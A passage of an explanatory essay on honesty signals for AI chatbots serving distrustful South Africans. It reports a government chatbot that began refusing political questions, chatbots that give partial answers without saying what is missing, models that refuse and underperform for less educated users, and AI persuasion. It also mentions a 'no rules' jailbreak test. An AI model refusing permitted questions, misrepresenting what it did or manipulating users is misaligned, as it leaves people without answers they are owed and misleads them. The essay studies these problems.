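Refusing would have been safer than giving a verdict without evidence. But most South Africans already think corruption is widespread in the president's office, so many could reasonably suspect a cover-up if a government chatbot declined to discuss corruption in the ruling party. The bot could instead have reported court rulings and official findings about people in each party, and explained that these do not support a single verdict on a whole party.

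A chatbot that suddenly starts refusing questions it used to answer can look even worse. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering some political questions. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, although the chatbot still debunked other claims of his. Users could not tell from the refusals whether officials had ordered the change or developers had made the system more cautious.

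### Language, correct answers and the official response

When GroundUp asked RSA Facts a question in isiZulu, the country's most common home language, it answered in English, though it answered an Afrikaans question in Afrikaans. Cedras describes only one question in each language, so this may not happen every time. For someone who can't read it, an answer in the wrong language can work like a refusal, but one that gives no reason. Another government chatbot for public servants, built with Meta and a company called Juicetel, can respond in nine of South Africa's official languages, according to SAnews' *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026). This is the department's own description. Public servants are also more likely than most South Africans to be comfortable in English.

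RSA Facts also correctly rejected rumours that the finance minister had resigned and that the government would cancel all identity documents issued before 2020. When GroundUp asked it to direct people to a fake grant website, it refused, gave the real address and warned about sites that steal personal information. It also refused to announce that the elections had been postponed, even when GroundUp told it to play a satirical bot with no rules, Cedras reports. GroundUp was looking for failures, so its examples cannot show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. The bot was also in a pilot phase, and its website still had placeholder text.

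GCIS does not appear to have responded publicly to the test. Three weeks later, on 20 November, the deputy minister, Kenny Morolong, set out some relevant standards in a speech at a conference for government communicators. He said that a named official should remain accountable for anything the government publishes with AI, and that people should be able to reach a person when an automated response fails them. He also wanted corrections to go out through the same channels as the original mistake. The speech (Morolong, 2026, *Meta for Government Summit 2026*) did not mention RSA Facts.

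The bot failed the first of these standards when GroundUp asked who had created it. It named two municipal officials in Mpumalanga, apparently because it had found them in a government contact directory. There is no sign that either was involved. Its mistakes would also be hard to correct. A department can issue a correction to a press statement, but a chatbot gives different answers in private conversations. Unless GCIS keeps records and can contact the users, a correction may never reach the people who saw the original answer or a screenshot of it.

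## Adjusting honesty signals to how much people trust

People who trust an AI system may read its signals differently from people who don't, so a developer could try showing the two groups different signals. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested this idea on individual users. Their AI assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low, and reasons to doubt it when trust was high.

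### An assistant that adapts to one user

Participants from Britain and the United States joined through Prolific. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree chose between two answers to tricky school science questions. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for a fictional patient. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Each version of the science task had 30 participants, and each version of the medical task had 20.

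The researchers mostly used a simulated assistant so they could control how often it was right. They looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the assistant's. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% the rest of the time. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower.

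In later experiments, when a user's trust was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer. These users then rejected right answers 13% to 31% less often, depending on the task and the assistant's calibration, and their accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These users then accepted wrong answers 10% to 23% less often, and their accuracy rose by 8% to 20%.

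Both kinds of explanation worked less well when every answer had one. Showing doctors a supporting explanation with every answer made them less accurate. In one version of the science task, the same practice led distrustful users to reject more right answers, perhaps because they had seen too many misleading explanations.

Trusting users also accepted fewer wrong answers when they simply had to wait ten seconds before deciding. Distrustful users did no better when they saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking. The message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning.

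In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated assistant with a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. With adaptation to trust, users rejected 44% of right answers at low trust, down from 65%, and accepted 42% of wrong answers at high trust, down from 56%. Accuracy across both groups rose from 58% to 68%.

The explanations seem to have done more than make distrustful users obedient. On the science questions, participants working alone were right 67% of the time and the calibrated assistant 71%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the assistant was right in only about 55% of the cases where they disagreed:

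(0.71 × 0.33) ÷ (0.71 × 0.33 + 0.29 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55

If 31 more people in every 100 had switched to the assistant's answer without thinking, accuracy would have risen by only about three percentage points. The measured gains were larger, so the explanations probably helped people judge which answers to accept.

The evidence is limited. The groups were small, and a few very distrustful users could account for much of the low-trust data. Adapting to users probably changed how much they trusted the assistant later, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may not be comparable. Users also had to wait 15 seconds before acting on a supporting explanation, and the wait itself may have helped.

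The assistant's only information about users' trust came from the ratings they gave after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers. Estimates from their best method had a correlation of 0.51 with users' ratings. None of their methods for detecting low or high trust scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An ordinary chatbot has even less information, because it rarely gets feedback on whether its answers were right.

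### From one user to a country

If a developer trying to reach distrustful South Africans set honesty signals by country instead of estimating each user's trust, everyone there would get the same signals, much like the constant explanations that worked badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supporting explanation improves 20 of every 100 decisions by distrustful users and worsens 15 of every 100 by trusting users. If 60% of users are distrustful, giving everyone the explanation improves 12 of every 100 decisions and worsens six. If 40% are distrustful, it improves eight and worsens nine.

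A country's reputation for low trust is also a poor guide to how much its people trust chatbots. In the 2023 KPMG survey, South Africans were far more willing to trust AI than Finns. A rule that reassured users where people distrust strangers and the police, and cautioned them elsewhere, would give South Africans reasons to believe the chatbot and Finns reasons to doubt it, which is the opposite of what their trust in AI calls for.

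The experiment also concerned a different kind of trust. Users rated how much they trusted the assistant to help them with the task, and they could see its record. Someone who suspects that a chatbot works for the government doubts its motives, and may see three sentences supporting an answer as a sales pitch.

A user may also post a screenshot of a chatbot's reply to a WhatsApp group of 256 people, and wording that suited the person who asked may not suit many of them. For a whole population, it makes more sense to design one good default and let people choose a voice note, another language or more detail for themselves.

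### What can change and what must stay the same

A developer can change many features of an answer without making it less honest.

| Feature | A reason to consider changing it |
|---|---|
| The wording of a doubt | Bilingual readers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English |
| Language | A South African government chatbot answered a question in isiZulu in English |
| Audio or text | Text messages and an empathetic podcast improved South Africans' discernment, while plain podcasts hardly did |
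| A reason for the doubt | Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered it |
| A cheap way to check | South Africans opened only about 11% of the links in fact-checks sent by text message |
| A named local source | Only 5.5% of AI citations on African crises were to organisations based in the country concerned |
| A stated reason for refusing | Nahar and colleagues found that a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare |

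These findings suggest changes to try, but none shows that a change would help distrustful readers use AI better. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that even weak citations can raise trust, so a chatbot should name a familiar local organisation only when that organisation's page supports the claim.

The claim, the confidence behind it and any admission of ignorance should be the same for every reader. Suppose a chatbot is 70% sure that a clinic in Soweto opens on Saturdays. It can answer in isiZulu or English, by text or voice, explain that its information is eight months old, and give the clinic's phone number. But it should not try to overcome a user's doubt by claiming to be 90% sure.

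Exaggerating doubt can also mislead readers. The distrustful reader in the worked example believed hedged answers far too much. A developer could correct this by making the hedge stronger than the evidence justifies, but trusting readers would then believe the answer too little, and anyone who discovered the practice would have good reason to ignore the system's hedges.

An AI system's confidence may still differ between languages if its accuracy does. ChatGPT did much worse in Akan than in English in the Ghanaian election test, so sounding equally sure in both would have misled Akan speakers. An honest system needs to be calibrated in each language, which may mean expressing more doubt in some.

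Users don't always prefer the most honest kind of refusal. Li and colleagues review research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating than ones that informed or redirected them. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that American users preferred partial compliance, but describes it as creating "an illusion of compliance" because the answer doesn't mention that anything is missing. An honest version would add a sentence saying what the system left out. Any reason it gives should also be the real one, unlike the rule about political figures that a model in the Oversight Board's study applied only to some leaders.

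### Manipulation

A company that knows how much each user trusts its chatbot could use that knowledge to influence them. Srinivasan and Thomason reject any such use that misrepresents the AI's beliefs, and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust. Their own false message that the AI was thinking, which didn't work, comes close to misrepresenting the AI's beliefs.

In their main method, the answer and the percentage stayed the same, but distrustful users read only arguments for the answer and trusting users read only arguments against it. The researchers defend some selectivity because explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they accept that it won't suit every setting. A more open design would show every user both sides and change only the order. The experiment didn't test this design, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit would remain.

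Chatbots can also be persuasive without much tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI was and how far it adapted its answers to the user. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to it, so banning personalisation wouldn't be enough to protect people from a manipulative system. People who thought the AI was more competent relied on it more, and so did people who knew more about AI. Teaching people about AI may therefore do little to protect them either.

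### Stereotypes

Tailoring honesty signals by country ignores how much people within a country disagree. Amugongo and colleagues asked Africans with an interest in AI whether everyone has the right to live as they want, whatever their community thinks. 53% of South Africans agreed and 52% of Nigerians disagreed. A chatbot that treated South Africans as individualists and Nigerians as communal could misjudge nearly half of each group. The samples from each country were small, but the results don't support adjusting honesty signals by country.

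Models have also served some users worse when given details about their background. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and a Claude model by adding short descriptions of the user. All three were less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 1.83% for Llama 3 and 0.03% for GPT-4. Some of Claude's responses to less educated users mocked the way they supposedly spoke.

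These models are long out of date, and current ones may behave better. But a system told to adapt to "low-trust users" could still give them worse answers. Developers can avoid much of this risk by offering everyone the same options, instead of using a phone number or accent to guess what people need. They should also check that accuracy doesn't fall for people who choose simpler wording.

### Undeserved trust, and a proposal to lower it

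Reassuring distrustful users does harm if their distrust was justified. Srinivasan and Thomason prepared a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Supporting every answer may be acceptable when an assistant is right 71% of the time, but not for voting questions in Akan that a chatbot mostly gets wrong. The researchers also point out that high trust is less of a problem if the AI is much more accurate than the user. Developers should therefore aim for users to rely on an AI more when it is more accurate, and not count higher trust as a success in itself.

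Amugongo and colleagues report a proposal from facial recognition research in Mozambique that AI systems should "dampen" the trust of vulnerable groups. For *Unmasking Trust* (2024), Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas surveyed 120 people in Mozambique and interviewed 13. They had argued in *Trust in Facial Recognition Systems* (2023) that users often misjudge the risks of such systems and trust them too little or too much.

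The proposal makes good sense for facial recognition. Someone the system misidentifies may face arrest, and often had no say in its use. If people trust the system too much, they have less reason to object. Amugongo and colleagues note that people can be unwilling to voice concerns where a community values unity or where they see themselves as having low status, so some may need encouragement to speak up.

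The case is weaker for a chatbot, because users can benefit from believing its right answers. Lowering trust in everything it says would make them reject some of those answers, as distrustful doctors rejected correct diagnoses. People with no doctor or lawyer to ask would lose the most. Constant warnings also helped less than targeted ones in the trust-adjusting experiment. A better version of the proposal would avoid having to decide which users are vulnerable and would lower trust where the system is less accurate, for example by telling all Akan speakers that it makes more mistakes in their language.

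### Creators who don't mention AI

Honesty signals also depend on the people who share a chatbot's answers. If an influencer posts a claim without the chatbot's hedge, followers won't see that the chatbot was uncertain.

For a UNESCO (2026) study, the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change surveyed 48 South African content creators and interviewed another 11. Only 33% said they consistently told audiences when they had used AI, according to The Media Online's *UNESCO study reveals risks facing South Africa's digital creators* (2026). In the interviews, creators worried that admitting AI use would make them seem less authentic and lose their audience's trust.

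This doesn't show that most creators hide their use of AI out of fear. The fear explanation comes from the interviews, and Net Influencer, a trade site, reports that the interviewees were not the people surveyed. Nearly a quarter of the 48 used AI regularly and another third used it occasionally, which is about 27 people. If the 33% who consistently disclosed their use is a share of all 48, that is 16 people, possibly more than half of those who used AI. Because the sample is so small, the 33% also has a margin of error of about 13 points.

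The study also found that 36% of the creators did not consistently verify information before sharing it, and that 34% treated likes and views as a sign of credibility. An AI system's mistake could therefore reach thousands of followers unchecked, with no sign of where it came from.

Creators have some reason to fear disclosing their use of AI. *Transparency is a Double‐Edged Sword* (Zhang, Mudavadi and Zhou, 2026) draws on interviews about AI in journalism, held in mid-2025 with 94 Kenyans, including journalists, influencers, policymakers and news readers. Most wanted journalists to disclose when they use AI. Many said this would not change their trust in a story, because they relied on the reputation of the journalist or outlet. Others said they would trust the story less because it lacked a human touch. A lecturer said that people who see an AI label "close their minds". None of the 21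 journalists thought disclosure would make no difference.

Another group said they would respect the journalist's honesty but also check the story, which one influencer called "trust but verify". This is close to the reaction designers of honesty signals might hope for. Zhang and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and asked how they expected to react, so the interviews don't show how common each reaction is.

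A creator who discloses AI use may lose followers to creators who don't. Shared rules would reduce this disadvantage, and 88% of the South African creators said ethical guidelines would be valuable. Similarly, if only one AI company's chatbot expresses doubt, users may conclude that it is less reliable than the others.

### How to test a signal

Researchers could test many of these ideas in South Africa if they measured more than trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Methods for improving this helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The reviewers stress that a trust score cannot show whether people rely on the right advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that chat records are not enough either,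 because they show what users say next but little of what they believe or decide.

In the experiment, researchers could first ask participants how much they trust chatbots, because seeing a wrong answer might change their trust. Each participant would then read one chatbot answer to a practical question, such as when a clinic opens. Half of the answers would be wrong. Participants could act on the answer immediately or first check it through a free phone line, and they would earn airtime if they ended up with the right information. Acting without checking would count as reliance.

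The researchers randomly assign half of the participants to a version of the chatbot that hedges when its confidence is low. This version must hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. The results in the table are invented.

| Trust in chatbots | Version | Rely on right answers | Rely on wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Without hedges | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| High | With hedges | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
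| Low | Without hedges | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Low | With hedges | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The signal works if it widens the gap between how much users rely on right answers and how much they rely on wrong ones. In this example it does that for trusting users, but it makes distrustful users equally more cautious about both. Researchers who measured only reliance on wrong answers would report success in both groups.

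To tell 60% from 50% in the last column of percentages, researchers need about 385 people in each arm, meaning each version of the chatbot:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, which is called its power. The middle bracket reflects how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many people.

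This calculation covers only wrong answers in the low-trust group. The table has eight percentages, so a study with 385 people for each would need 3,080. That is still too few to detect a 10-point change in a gap, because each change combines the chance variation in four percentages. In the low-trust group, the study would have 80% power to detect a change of about 14 points, and a 10-point change would take about 740 people for each percentage. To show that the signal widens the gap 15 points more for trusting users than for distrustful ones, researchers would need about 4,350 people altogether. A study of that size is possible, since the South African fact-checking experiment recruited nearly 9,000.

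Researchers could save money by showing each person several answers, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.4, which is a guess, ten decisions from one person provide about as much information as one decision each from two people. With ten decisions per person, each arm would then need about 177 people instead of 385. It would need only 39 if the decisions were independent.

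Measuring only the gap between reliance on right and wrong answers would undervalue a signal that encourages checking. If a free phone number leads people to check right and wrong answers equally often, reliance on both falls and the gap may not change, but people end up better informed. Researchers should therefore also record what participants believe at the end. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This shows whether the AI changed their minds, but it may make them think harder than they would at home.

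Who takes part matters as much as how many do. Online panels miss many of the people most likely to distrust a chatbot, so researchers would need to recruit in person and in participants' home languages. They should also ask separately about doubts over the chatbot's competence and doubts over its motives, because a hedge may work for people with one kind of doubt and fail for those with the other.
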